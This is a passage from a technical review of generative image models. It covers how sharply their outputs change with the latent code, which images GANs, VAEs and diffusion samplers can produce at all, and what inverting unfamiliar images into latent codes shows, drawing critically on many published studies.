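Perceptual distance is meant to correct for this. A network trained on another task, such as classifying photographs or matching them to captions, computes a list of features for each image, and the distance between two images is the distance between their features. If A is the Jacobian of the feature network, the squared distance for a small latent step dz becomes dzᵀJᵀAᵀAJ dz. Moving in some latent directions can then change the pixels a great deal and the features hardly at all.

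Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Determinism of Randomness* that moving a diffusion model's latent code in most directions doesn't change the meaning of the image. A deterministic sampler is invertible, so different codes give different images. But many images have the same meaning, so a code can move a long way without changing what the image shows. They assume that only a small number of directions, far fewer than the number of latent coordinates, affect meaning.

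Their measurements support uneven sensitivity more clearly than they support this assumption. In one test, they probed six random directions and the response involved nearly all six, but this result can't show whether there are ten sensitive directions or ten thousand. In another, they used the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt to pick a direction likely to matter. Across six models for images, video and 3D shapes, a step in that direction changed the features 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as the average random step of the same length. It also had more effect than a step in any of the 32 random directions they tried. One might expect a larger ratio if random directions barely affected meaning, although the chosen direction may not be the most sensitive one.

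### Separated modes

Suppose half of the training images show lions, half show mountains, and very few show anything in between. The prior is a single Gaussian cloud, so somewhere in it the generator has to turn one code into a lion and a neighbouring code into a mountain. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved a lower limit on how sharply the image must change with the code there.

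The proof starts from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which sets a minimum on the probability near a region's border. If a region of latent space has prior probability p, a thin layer of thickness ε just outside its border has probability at least about ε · φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the density of a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and Φ(x) is the probability that such a Gaussian falls below x. For p = ½, this minimum is about 0.4ε in any number of dimensions, and a flat border achieves it.

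The next step carries the layer into image space. Let A be the set of images nearer to the lion mode than to the mountain mode, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of G. Any code within ε/L of a code for an image in A must produce an image within ε of A. The images in a layer of thickness ε around A therefore have at least as much probability as the codes in a layer of thickness ε/L. Dividing by ε gives

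L × (probability per unit thickness at the border of A) ≥ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

If few images lie along the border, the generator's Lipschitz constant L has to be large. If none do, no generator with a finite L can reproduce the distribution exactly.

For two equally likely Gaussian modes of standard deviation s, with centres a distance Δ apart, the border is the plane halfway between them. The probability per unit thickness there is exp(−Δ²/8s²) / (s√(2π)), and φ(0) is 1/√(2π), so

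L ≥ s · exp(Δ²/8s²).

The generator can be less steep when the two modes have unequal probabilities. If one has 10 percent of the probability and the other has 90 percent, the lower bound on steepness falls to 44 percent of its value for equally probable modes.

Salmona and colleagues also proved that in one dimension the least steep generator is the one that keeps points in order, sending the lowest tenth of codes to the lowest tenth of outputs, and so on. For the two equal modes, its slope at the midpoint is exactly s · exp(Δ²/8s²), so the bound cannot be improved. The map is steep only over a narrow range of codes. The table gives the values for s = 1.

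| Distance Δ between the centres | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant | Latent distance that covers the middle half of the line between the centres |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.4 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 90 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.0000007 |

At Δ = 20, only about three in ten million randomly sampled codes fall in the steep strip, but every continuous path from a code for a lion to a code for a mountain must cross it.

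The isoperimetric inequality also limits how far most codes can be from a lion code, whether the generator is steep or gentle. If lions take up half of the prior probability and mountains the other half, at least 68 percent of the mountain codes are within a distance of 1 from a lion code, and at least 95 percent are within 2. A typical code for Stable Diffusion has 16,384 coordinates and a length of 128, so both distances are less than 2 percent of its length. Even if lions had only 1 percent of the probability, at least 99 percent of all codes would be within 4.7 of a lion code.

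A step this short changes the image a great deal only if it goes in the right direction. A random step of length 1 in this space typically moves only about 0.008 along any particular direction, so it can leave the image almost unchanged, while a carefully chosen step of the same length replaces the image's subject.

### How VAEs, GANs and diffusion models handle two modes

Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from two Gaussian modes, centred at −m and m, each with standard deviation 1. The VAE and the GAN each had a one-dimensional latent space. With m = 10, the VAE produced both modes but also many numbers between them. The GAN produced almost no numbers in the gap but missed parts of the modes. The diffusion model had neither problem.

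The GAN's generator was much steeper than the VAE's decoder. Each put about as little probability in the gap between the modes as its Lipschitz constant allowed. As the modes moved apart, both soon fell far short of the Lipschitz constant needed for an exact match, which is 5 × 10²¹ at m = 10.

The image experiment used 10,000 noisy copies each of one handwritten 3 and one handwritten 7 from MNIST. The VAE and the GAN, which had 784 latent coordinates, failed to reproduce the noisy copies. The diffusion model reproduced the two clusters without filling the gap between them, but in the wrong proportions. All three models did better on the full set of real 3s and 7s, probably because real digits vary enough to bring the two groups closer together.

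A diffusion model can be steep overall even if its network is not, because it applies the network many times. The stretching from successive steps multiplies if it acts along the same direction. Fifty steps that each stretch by 9.4 percent give a total stretch factor of 90, which is enough for Δ = 6. Even the factor of 5 × 10²¹ needed for Δ = 20 requires only about 2.7 per step. Salmona and colleagues consider this a probable explanation for their results, since the network itself stayed much less steep than the GAN's generator. They also mention the fresh noise that their sampler adds at every step as an explanation, but they did not test the two separately.

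Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, calculated how quickly neighbouring points separate in a deterministic sampler. Their example has two equal modes at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation σ, and noise that enters at a constant rate β during training. If two points lie on either side of the midpoint, the gap between them grows at the end of sampling at the rate

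λ = (β/2) · (1 + (1 − σ²)/σ⁴).

For σ = 0.5 this is 6.5β, and for σ = 0.1 it is about 4,950β. As σ approaches zero, the rate grows without limit.

This is the growth rate at the last moment of the run, and it is lower earlier. Adding up the rate over a full run from pure noise gives a total stretch of σ · exp(1/(2σ²)), which is 3.7 for σ = 0.5 and 5 × 10²⁰ for σ = 0.1. This equals the bound from Salmona and colleagues for Δ = 2, because a deterministic sampler in one dimension keeps points in order. The steepness therefore comes from the data, and a diffusion model that fits these modes perfectly must have it.

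Whether natural images form well-separated modes is less clear. Salmona and colleagues call it an open problem, and they suggest that GANs may do well on faces because face datasets have no such modes. Brown, however, found that common image datasets form disconnected sets. The answer probably depends on the dataset, because there are many possible faces between any two people's faces, but few photographs show something between a lion and a mountain.

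### Lions and mountains in Stable Diffusion

Lobashev and colleagues looked for such boundaries in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 called Dreamshaper 8. They drew three random codes and explored the flat slice that contains them,

z = z₀ + α(z₁ − z₀) + β(z₂ − z₀),

with α and β between 0 and 1 (this β is a coordinate, not the noise rate). They rescaled each code to keep it on the Gaussian shell, and generated 60,000 images with a deterministic sampler of 50 steps. They did this for three slices, always with the prompt "High quality picture, 4k, detailed".

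To map a slice, they measured how much two images differed by the distance between the images' CLIP embeddings. They then fitted a function of α and β whose second derivatives serve as a metric, much like JᵀJ. The slice divided into regions, which they call phases by analogy with ice and water. Inside a region, the image changed gradually, and the shortest path between two codes under the fitted metric was nearly straight. At the boundaries between regions, the metric changed abruptly and the shortest paths bent.

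One boundary separated lions from mountains. When the experimenters magnified it until neighbouring images differed by only 10⁻⁵ in α or β, the images still switched back and forth between lions and mountains. The pattern looked similar at each magnification, like a fractal, down to differences of 10⁻⁸, which they describe as the limit of the float16 number format.

A difference of 10⁻⁵ in α is larger than it sounds, because the code moves by that difference multiplied by the distance between two codes. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture, that distance is about 181, so the code moves by roughly 0.002. In the two-mode calculation, the steep strip is this narrow when the centres are about 13 standard deviations apart. Separated modes can therefore explain a switch over such a short distance, but two modes alone would give a smooth boundary rather than a fractal one.

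Rounding may explain some of the fine structure. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring float16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart, but a change of 10⁻⁵ in α shifts a typical coordinate by only 0.000014. If the codes were in float16, most coordinates would not change, and about one in 35 would jump by 0.0005. The value 10⁻⁸ is close to the smallest positive float16 number (6 × 10⁻⁸), but the gap between ordinary values is much larger. Repeating the magnification at higher precision would show how much of the pattern comes from the model rather than from rounding.

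Lobashev and colleagues conclude that the Lipschitz constant diverges at the boundary. This cannot be literally true of a sampler with 50 steps. Each step has a finite Lipschitz constant over any bounded set of codes, so the whole run does too, and in exact arithmetic, magnifying the boundary would eventually stop revealing new detail. The theorem behind their fitted metric also requires smoothness, which they acknowledge fails at the boundaries. But the switch is visible in the images and does not depend on the metric.

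The prompt is a further limitation. It specifies quality but no subject, so the noise determines whether the image shows a lion or a mountain. A prompt that asked for a lion would remove this boundary, and the remaining differences would probably be in composition, in line with Schaerf's findings. The experiment covers three slices of one model with one very open prompt, so it shows that sharp boundaries exist but not how common they are in ordinary use.

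The boundaries also depend on how the experimenters compared images. A second network could recover α and β from each image's pixels, and the map fitted to its output was smooth. Every image evidently retains traces of its code in its pixels, even where the subject switches. Adding a little noise during sampling also blurred the boundaries in the CLIP map, but the code then no longer determines the image.

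### Where the denoising direction switches

*The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (Sakamoto and Sakamoto, 2026) analyses the same kind of switching for data with more complicated shapes than two Gaussian modes. At low noise, a diffusion model moves each point roughly toward the nearest part of the data. Some points have more than one nearest part, and the set of all such points is called a projection caustic. In the example of phones on the Earth's surface, the centre of the Earth is such a point because it is equally far from every place on the surface.

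Near a caustic, the denoising direction is a weighted average of the directions toward the competing parts. The weight of part j is proportional to

B_j · exp(−S_j/2σ²),

where S_j is the squared distance to that part, σ is the current noise level, and B_j depends mainly on how dense and how curved the data are there. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely points at −1 and 1. As x moves from −σ² to σ², the weight of the right-hand point rises from 12 to 88 percent. With σ = 0.1, that is a move of only 0.02. The switching layer therefore shrinks as the noise level falls, and two sampling runs that pass on opposite sides of it can end in different places.

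To test this, Sakamoto and Sakamoto disturbed sampling runs at different stages and measured how much the final image changed. In a model trained on CIFAR-10, the perceptual change correlated strongly with a score based on how sharply the denoising direction turns, with an average correlation of 0.93 over five runs. The relationship was weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5, and it reversed for one of six prompts, a mixture of a mountain and a lion.

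They also changed the prompt partway through a run, at a moment chosen with the same score. When the prompt switched from a golden retriever to a volcanic eruption, the final image still showed the dog, with lava-like elements added. In the reverse order, it showed the volcano with dog-like features. These experiments concern the intermediate states of a run, so they help show when the main subject is settled, but they do not measure how close two starting codes can be and still produce different subjects.

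### Contradictory prompts

Liang and colleagues asked whether latent space is less stable when the prompt describes something impossible. They paired ordinary prompts with contradictory ones, such as a chicken with teeth, a melting chair or a penguin flying high in the sky. They call the contradictory prompts "out-of-distribution", which here means that the prompt contains an unusual combination, not that anyone checked the images against the training data.

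For each code, they measured how quickly the most sensitive direction turns as the code moves, a form of curvature they call local complexity. They also measured how much fine detail changes in the image along that direction. With ordinary prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.41, so the direction tended to turn faster where it changed more fine detail. With contradictory prompts, the correlation fell to 0.08, a loss they call geometric decoupling. The correlation between overall stretch and detail hardly changed, from 0.84 to 0.82.

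The paper also claims that contradictory prompts greatly increase both curvature and stretch, but its own detection test does not support this. When one image is picked at random from each group, the one with the contradictory prompt has the higher curvature only about 43 percent of the time and the greater stretch about 20 percent of the time. The evidence supports only a weaker link, between curvature and detail.

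In another experiment, Liang and colleagues moved between pairs of codes in 20 steps along the spherical path, using the same codes for both kinds of prompt. With contradictory prompts, the path through the compressed image space was about 18 percent longer, although its endpoints were only about 4 percent further apart. They take this as evidence of abrupt jumps, but the paths were longer throughout, with no sign that a few large jumps caused the difference. The average step grew by about 17 percent and the largest by only 7 to 11 percent, depending on how one averages, so the largest step was slightly smaller relative to the average than with the other prompts.

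### Training smoother latent spaces

Engineers can make a generator less steep by penalising large entries in its Jacobian or by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. Salmona and colleagues note that the GANs BigGAN and StyleGAN2 use constraints of this kind. VAEs are smooth partly because their training implicitly limits the decoder's Jacobian.

The lower bound implies that if the modes are far apart, a smoother generator must either drop some of them or produce faulty images between them. When Salmona and colleagues limited their one-dimensional GAN to a Lipschitz constant of 1, it concentrated on a single mode. When they then used a penalty that let the constant rise to about 5, 15 and 25, the GAN began to produce both modes, but its training became increasingly prone to collapse.

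A model can avoid this problem by using several generators, or a prior with separate clusters, instead of relying on one Gaussian cloud to cover everything. A class label or a prompt has a similar effect because it selects a group of images before the latent code is used, which leaves the generator with fewer modes to separate.

Liang and colleagues cite Smooth Diffusion, a 2024 method meant to make the latent spaces of diffusion models smoother. They also propose a training penalty on variation in curvature, but have not tested it. They compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 with its Turbo version, which has the same architecture but went through a further round of training called distillation. Contradictory prompts reduced the correlation between curvature and detail by 54 percent in Turbo, compared with 80 percent in the original. But the correlation for ordinary prompts was also lower in Turbo,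 at 0.34. Training clearly affects these measurements, but the comparison does not establish that Turbo's latent space is smoother.

### Does sensitivity lead to new territory?

Small steps in latent space can cause large changes in the image, but this alone does not show that a search through latent space will find images unlike the training data. That conclusion also requires that large changes lead to such images, and that a generator whose output changes sharply with the latent code can produce more images than one whose output changes gradually.

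Small steps in the latent space change the image a great deal only in some places and directions. Inside the regions that Lobashev and colleagues mapped, the image changed gradually. Pixel distance also makes some changes look larger than they are, as when the disc moves by one pixel.

A large change need not produce an unfamiliar image either. The step of 10⁻⁵ in Stable Diffusion changed a lion into a mountain, and the training data for such a model contain plenty of both. Steepness can even be a sign of copying. Suppose a generator has memorised two photographs and produces only slightly noisy copies of them. Because its modes are extremely narrow, s is close to zero and the bound s · exp(Δ²/8s²) is enormous, so the generator is extremely steep.

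Steepness is linked to rarity to some extent, because stretching spreads the model's probability more thinly. The model therefore rarely produces the images in the steep strip between two modes, and a search there would find them. But they are rare under the model's distribution, which may differ from the training distribution, and many are failed blends of a lion and a mountain.

A generator can become much steeper without reaching any new images. Suppose a generator G has a two-dimensional latent space, and before applying G we rotate each code about the origin by an angle of k times its squared length. This twist moves codes around circles centred on the origin, so it leaves the Gaussian prior unchanged. It is also smooth and reversible, so every image still has a code. The twisted generator therefore produces the same images with the same probabilities. But with k = 1,000, a small outward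 step from a code of length 1 moves the input to G about 2,000 times as far as before, which makes the generator much steeper there.

A generator's steepness determines how fast its output changes as the latent code moves, not which images it can reach. For example, if G(z) = z, with one latent coordinate for each pixel value, the Lipschitz constant is only 1, but the reachable set is the whole of image space. That set includes every photograph anyone could ever take, although random codes would give only static.

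Latent search has one real advantage, which comes from the Gaussian prior rather than from steepness. Even if a group of images has a total probability of only one in a trillion, the isoperimetric inequality implies that half of all codes are within a distance of about 7 of a code that produces one of those images, whatever the generator. That distance is short compared with the typical code's length of 128, so a search could find images that random sampling would practically never produce. But the calculation assumes that some codes produce those images.

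## Which images a generative model can produce at all

A search through latent space can find an image only if some code produces it. The set of images that have codes differs greatly between families of model. A GAN with a few hundred latent coordinates can produce almost none of the possible images, while a normalizing flow has a code for every possible array of pixels, including static. Whether a model can produce an image is a separate question from how often random codes produce it.

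### Generators with few latent coordinates

A smooth map cannot raise the dimension of a set. A generator with 512 latent coordinates is almost linear near any code, so it maps a small patch of latent space to a patch of image space with at most 512 dimensions. The set of images the generator can produce consists of these patches, so it has no volume in an image space of 3,145,728 dimensions.

Counting leads to the same conclusion without assuming smoothness. If a computer stores each of the 512 coordinates in 32 bits, there are at most 2 to the power 16,384 codes, or about 10⁴⁹³². There are about 10 to the power 7.6 million possible pictures of 1024 by 1024 pixels, so almost all of them have no code.

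The figure of 512 assumes that the generator has no other random input. StyleGAN also adds random numbers inside its layers to vary fine details such as the placement of hairs. If a user can vary those numbers too, they count as latent coordinates, and the reachable set can have many more dimensions.

A surface with no volume can still pass close to a given image. If the surface were flat, the reachable image closest to a picture of static would typically reproduce only 1/6,144 of its squared contrast, the ratio of 512 latent dimensions to 3,145,728 pixel values. A trained model's surface is curved, and it can pass near many photographs while staying far from nearly all static.

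*Regularising Inverse Problems with Generative Machine Learning Models* (Duff, Campbell and Ehrhardt, 2021) tested autoencoders, VAEs and GANs on image reconstruction, where a program recovers a picture from blurred or incomplete measurements. One method accepts only pictures in a generator's reachable set. In earlier work with this method, more measurements eventually stopped improving the result, possibly because the true picture was not in the set. The paper found that the restriction could work well, but that allowing small departures from the set gave more consistent results. A picture may therefore lie slightly outside a model's reachable set even if it is the kind of picture the model was trained on.

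### Models with a code for every image

A deterministic diffusion sampler, like a normalizing flow, can have a code for every array of pixels, even though its network isn't designed to be invertible. The sampler follows the equation dx/dt = v(x, t), where the network computes the direction v. If v changes at a limited rate as x changes, exactly one path passes through each point at each time. One can then start from any array and follow its path back to the initial noise, which is its code.

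A real sampler takes a limited number of steps, and long steps can make separate paths merge, so this argument does not fully cover it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that such samplers still reach every output. A single step of length h moves x to x + h·v(x). To end at a target y, the step has to start from a point that satisfies

x = y − h·v(x).

Suppose v is continuous and its length never exceeds M. Then the right-hand side maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + hM around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is a valid starting point x. Repeating the argument for each earlier step gives a code for y. The proof does not rule out several codes for the same image.

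Jiang and Haghtalab derive the limit on v from normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values to a fixed size and typically come first in current diffusion networks. Their result holds for all settings of the weights except a set of zero volume, so it also applies to an untrained network with random weights. They point out that the identity function can also produce every output, and that even when a code exists, there may be no efficient way to find it. A model's ability to produce every image is therefore not evidence that it has learned anything about unfamiliar ones.

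If the data lie exactly on a surface, a generator can produce every image only because its sampler is imperfect. A perfect sampler that ran until no noise remained would move every point onto the surface and could produce only images on it. Real samplers can produce other images because the network's output is bounded or because they stop at a small noise level. Suppose a model has learned a single image x₀ and stops at noise level 0.01. Its generator is then G(z) = x₀ + 0.01z, and any array y has the code 100(y − x₀). If y differs from x₀ by about 0.5 at each pixel, the coordinates of its code are about 50, while typical coordinates are about 1. The generator can produce y from this code, but the prior will practically never produce the code.

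A model that can produce any image can produce the images off the data manifold that Ord's hyperpolation refers to, as well as every kind of faulty image. For reconstruction, Duff and colleagues want a generator that can produce everything similar to its training data and nothing far from it. An invertible model cannot meet the second requirement.

### The autoencoder in latent diffusion

Under the conditions above, a latent diffusion model can produce every point in its compressed space but not every image. In Stable Diffusion at 512 by 512 pixels, each possible array of 16,384 compressed numbers has a code. The decoder enlarges each array into an image, so the images form a set of at most 16,384 dimensions, about 2 percent as many as image space has.

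Changing the prompt cannot enlarge the set of images the model can produce, because every image passes through the same decoder. It can only change which codes lead to which images. Encoding and decoding a picture without running the diffusion model gives a rough check of whether the model could produce it. If fine lettering or film grain comes out altered, the diffusion model probably cannot restore it.

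### Images between separated modes

A Gaussian prior covers the whole latent space, which is connected, and a continuous map sends connected sets to connected sets. The reachable set of a continuous generator is therefore connected. If the support of the training distribution has several separate pieces and the generator reaches more than one of them, it must also produce images in the gaps between them.

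Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, calculated how often this has to happen. They used precision, the share of generated images that fall within the support of the training distribution. Suppose the support has two equally probable pieces a distance Δ apart, and a generator with Lipschitz constant L produces both equally often. The codes for the two pieces must then be at least Δ/L apart, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality sets a minimum on the probability between them. The precision a must satisfy

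a + (Δ / (L√(2π))) · exp(−[Φ⁻¹(a/2)]²/2) ≤ 1.

Precision is at most 96 percent when Δ/L = 0.1 and at most 64 percent when Δ/L = 1. Steeper generators map fewer latent codes to images outside the data distribution, which agrees with the Lipschitz bound for separated modes.

More modes mean more borders in latent space. Tanielian and colleagues proved, under some conditions on how the modes divide the latent space, that precision falls towards zero as the number of modes grows if the distance between them and the steepness stay fixed. In *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2023) derived a limit for a finite number m of equally probable modes. For a steep enough generator with at least m − 1 latent coordinates, and modes that are small compared with the distances between them, it is

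a ≤ 1 − ε · √(log m) · e^(−3/2),

where ε is the smallest distance between two modes divided by L. With ε = 0.1, at least 3 percent of the images must be faulty for ten modes and at least 6 percent for a thousand. The loss grows slowly, although this is only a minimum.

According to the same paper, the best way to divide the latent space is to place m points at equal distances from each other around the origin and assign each code to the nearest point. Each mode gets a cone of codes, and all the cones meet at the origin. When Issenhuth and colleagues trained a GAN with three latent coordinates on three kinds of MNIST digit, its latent space divided in almost this way, like the blades of a propeller. They also found that discarding codes that do not fit such an arrangement improved the performance of GANs.

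Images from the gaps between modes are strictly beyond the training data, because they lie outside its support, but most are defects. Tanielian and colleagues sorted generated images by the size of the generator's Jacobian, which is large in these gaps. The images with the largest Jacobians included digits that could be a 0 or a 6, and shoes with unrealistic shapes.

They proposed to reject such codes by adding about ten small random steps to each code, measuring how far the image moves, and discarding the codes whose images move most. In a toy example with nine clusters of points in a plane, keeping the 70 percent of samples whose outputs moved least gave almost perfect precision. The gain was smaller for images. Keeping 80 percent of the samples raised precision from 91.2 to 93.3 percent on MNIST and from 86.3 to 89.8 percent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Recall, the share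 of real images that the model covers, fell from 93.7 to 91.8 percent on MNIST and from 88.2 to 84.9 percent on Fashion-MNIST.

The method also improved results for varied classes, such as bubbles, in BigGAN, a large GAN that generates pictures of a chosen ImageNet class. For uniform classes, such as parachutes, the standard method of drawing codes closer to the origin already worked well.

These measurements count an image as correct if it is close enough to real images in a classifier's feature space. A good picture of a new kind would therefore count as an error, and the filter might remove it along with the failed digits.

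### Codes outside the prior

A user can also give the generator codes that the prior would almost never produce. Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018) tried this in *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* with a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, trained on 64-by-64-pixel pictures of celebrities' faces. Most of their models had 100 latent coordinates.

Codes much shorter than typical ones still produced faces, though less varied ones. The model learned to make faces from such short codes only late in training. Much longer codes produced unrealistic pictures with extremely saturated colours.

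ReLU, the activation function inside the network, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the code therefore doubles every internal value, apart from the effect of fixed offsets. The last layer squeezes the results into the range from −1 to 1, so large values end up near one of those limits. For example, a pixel value of 0.5 before this step becomes 0.46. Ignoring offsets, multiplying the code by five raises the value before this step to 2.5, which becomes 0.99.

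Leśniak and colleagues trained a DCGAN with the last 50 coordinates of every code set to zero. Afterwards, they set the first 50 to zero instead and drew the last 50 at random. The images were still sensible, even though training had never used these directions. When they tripled the values in the unused directions and added them to ordinary codes, many images became unrealistic.

The codes were outside the prior, but the sensible images were still faces, so they are probably not evidence that the model can produce new kinds of images. A weight that always multiplies zero gets no training signal, so the weights for the unused coordinates should have kept their random starting values. These coordinates then pass a random mixture of numbers to the later layers, which turn it into a face as they do with other inputs of moderate size.

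Leśniak and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, and the result for short codes does not hold for every model. Bodin and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion failed at the origin. Short codes may also do worse when the data have many separated modes, because all the borders between modes meet at the origin in the arrangement that Issenhuth and colleagues describe.

### Finding GAN codes for unfamiliar images

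The most direct way to test whether a generator can produce a given image is to search for a latent code that produces it. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) did this for DCGANs that generate 32 by 32 pixel images. They trained the models on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) or ColorMNIST (MNIST with coloured backgrounds). They took 128 target images from other collections, 32 each of handwritten characters, faces, shoes and objects from classes not in CIFAR-10.

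For each target, the search started from a random code z and changed it step by step to reduce the squared difference between G(z) and the target. A penalty kept the mean, variance and two other statistics of the code's coordinates close to those of a Gaussian. The table converts the average squared errors for the Gaussian prior into typical errors per pixel value, on the usual 0–255 scale.

| Training data | 100 latent coordinates | 256 | 512 |
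|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26 | 18 | 15 |
| SVHN | 35 | 27 | 25 |
| ColorMNIST | 64 | 59 | 53 |

The CIFAR-10 and SVHN models produced recognisable copies of the targets, while the ColorMNIST model failed. Pasquini and colleagues found that models trained on more varied images had lower errors. Models that generate a chosen class could also produce the targets, whichever class the experimenters selected, though with larger errors. GANs with a different, ResNet-based architecture were much harder to make produce the targets, even when trained on CIFAR-10.

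All the codes in the table passed a statistical test of whether their coordinates could have come from a Gaussian. A code that passes does not look unusual on its own, but random sampling might still never produce a code near it. The penalty raised the error for the CIFAR-10 model with 512 coordinates from 13 to 15.

The small size of the pictures partly explains the success. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, which is six times the number of latent coordinates (512). A 1024 by 1024 picture has 6,144 times as many values as latent coordinates, so a generator for large pictures has far less freedom to match an arbitrary target.

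A failed search is also hard to interpret, because the code may not exist or the search may have missed it. Even when a search succeeds, other codes may produce the same image. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) points out that a generator has a well-defined inverse on its reachable set only if different codes always give different images, which an ordinary network does not guarantee.

### GANs and diffusion models compared

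In *Understanding the Generalization of Pretrained Diffusion Models on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Ramachandran, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2024) compared inversion in three GANs and three diffusion models. The diffusion models were trained only on faces from the Flickr-Faces-HQ collection. One GAN was trained on the same faces and inverted with SPHInX, a method designed for unfamiliar images. The other two, BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL, were trained on ImageNet. The researchers tried to invert ImageNet photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects, simple geometric shapes and quick drawings.

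The diffusion models reconstructed all four kinds of target better than the GANs did. Converted to a scale from 0 to 255, their typical error was between 6 and 7 for ImageNet photographs and about 7 for sketches. The best GAN had errors of about 11 for the photographs and 21 for the sketches. BigGAN had an error of about 17 on ImageNet, its own training set, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the GANs' poor results.

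Ramachandran and colleagues attribute the difference to "prior holes", regions of latent space that the prior covers but the codes from inversion do not. They argue that diffusion models have no such holes because adding noise to any image eventually gives a standard Gaussian. This is true of the random noising process, which erases the image. But Bodin and colleagues found that the codes from deterministic inversion, which preserves the image, can fail a test for being Gaussian.

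A simpler explanation is that diffusion codes have far more coordinates than the usual GAN code. Much of the latent diffusion model's remaining error probably comes from its autoencoder. The model's low error on sketches suggests that an autoencoder trained on faces can represent many other pictures.

### What a reconstruction proves

In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested a diffusion model trained only on 256 by 256 pixel photographs of dogs. They inverted pictures of dogs and other subjects with a deterministic sampler, ran the sampler forwards to reconstruct them, and measured the mean absolute error over 1,000 test images. The error was 0.073 for both dogs and human faces, and ranged from 0.067 to 0.077 for churches, bedrooms, galaxies and simulated radiation from cosmic dust.

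Unfamiliar pictures were therefore no harder to reconstruct than pictures of dogs. This is expected of a nearly invertible procedure, which returns whatever image goes in, with some error from the finite number of steps. Similarly, an encryption program can turn any document into random-looking text and back, but nobody would expect to find a new document by decrypting random text.

A good reconstruction is more informative for a GAN because the code has fewer numbers than the image, so success means that the generator's surface passes near the target. The ColorMNIST models failed, which confirms that this does not happen automatically. But the search compares each attempt with the target and uses the difference to choose the next step. Without the target, nothing would have directed it towards a shoe or a handwritten character.

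Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary random codes always led back to the training domain. They also inverted a human face and regenerated it with increasing amounts of fresh noise during sampling, which gradually turned the picture into a dog. The code for the face therefore works only with a deterministic or nearly deterministic sampler.

They also studied where the codes for unfamiliar pictures lie. For each kind of picture, including dogs, two codes were on average 607 to 612 apart, compared with about 627 expected for two random codes from the prior. The codes for unfamiliar pictures thus had nearly normal lengths, unlike those in the example of a model that has learned a single image. Yet a linear classifier could tell them from the codes for dogs with 97 to 100 percent accuracy, so each kind of picture occupied its own region.

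The centres of these regions were 26 to 61 units from the centre of the codes for dogs. Part of this distance is sampling error. If each centre is an average of 1,000 codes, two sets drawn from the same Gaussian would have centres about 20 units apart. After this correction, the centre for human faces is about 27 units from the centre for dogs, or about 6 percent of the length of a typical code.

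A rough calculation shows why random sampling never finds the faces even though they are close. If the codes for each subject form a Gaussian cloud, and the cloud for dogs stands in for the prior, the chance that a random code lies closer to the centre for faces than to the centre for dogs is about 10⁻⁴⁰. A search could easily cover 27 units, but it would need the right direction.

### New images near inverted codes

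The strongest evidence that inversion can lead to something new comes from sampling near the codes it finds. Zhu and colleagues inverted 1,000 pictures of a target subject in a model that had not trained on that subject. They then fitted a Gaussian to the resulting codes, drew a random point from it, and moved along a spherical path from one of the inverted codes towards that point. They discarded about 84 percent of the candidates because their distances and angles to other codes were unusual, and generated images from the rest, all without changing the model's weights.

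They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better results. Their scores, averaged over several models, were 78 for dogs, 65 for human faces, 65 for churches and 63 for bedrooms. Briefly fine-tuning the models on the new images gave scores between 191 and 230. Two methods that use CLIP scored between 59 and 74, but they had the easier task of editing existing images. Diffusion models trained directly on churches or bedrooms usually score below 10, so the new images were still far below the quality of ordinary generation.

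The method did relatively better on subjects very different from the training data. Astrophysicists rated its galaxies 2.9 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for one editing method. For the radiation simulations, the ratings were only 1.5 and 1.4. Zhu and colleagues explain that the codes for very different subjects are further from those for the training data, so the sampler is less likely to turn them into familiar images. The study was later published at NeurIPS as *A Sampling-Based Domain Generalization Study with Diffusion Generative Models*.

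These images are more than reconstructions, because nobody supplied them. But some novelty near an inverted code is guaranteed, because any continuous model, however it was trained, gives a slightly different picture for a code close enough to the original. The important question is how far one can move before the picture deteriorates or turns into a dog. Zhu and colleagues answer it mainly with example pictures, and they acknowledge that the new images were less diverse when the target subject was close to the training data.

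Ramachandran and colleagues needed fewer examples. They inverted a small set of pictures and sampled codes along the arc between each pair, so ten pictures gave 45 arcs. Without any fine-tuning, one of their face models had FID scores of 63.1 for babies and 35.5 for people in sunglasses, compared with 63.3 and 35.6 for the best competing method, which adapts to each new set. These targets are fairly close to the training data because they are also photographs of faces. The researchers also show varied pictures of cars and fruit from ten examples each, but give no scores for them.

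In both studies, the supplied pictures determined where to search, so the results show that a frozen model can extend a set of unfamiliar images once it is given that set. It is less clear how much the model's training contributes, because the numerical comparisons are with adaptation and editing methods, not with an untrained network or a direct blend of the supplied pictures. An untrained network could also reconstruct the supplied pictures, but the images between them would probably look like double exposures. Comparing trained and untrained networks would show how much training on dogs helps a model generate images of churches.

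## Why trained models produce images that were not in the training set

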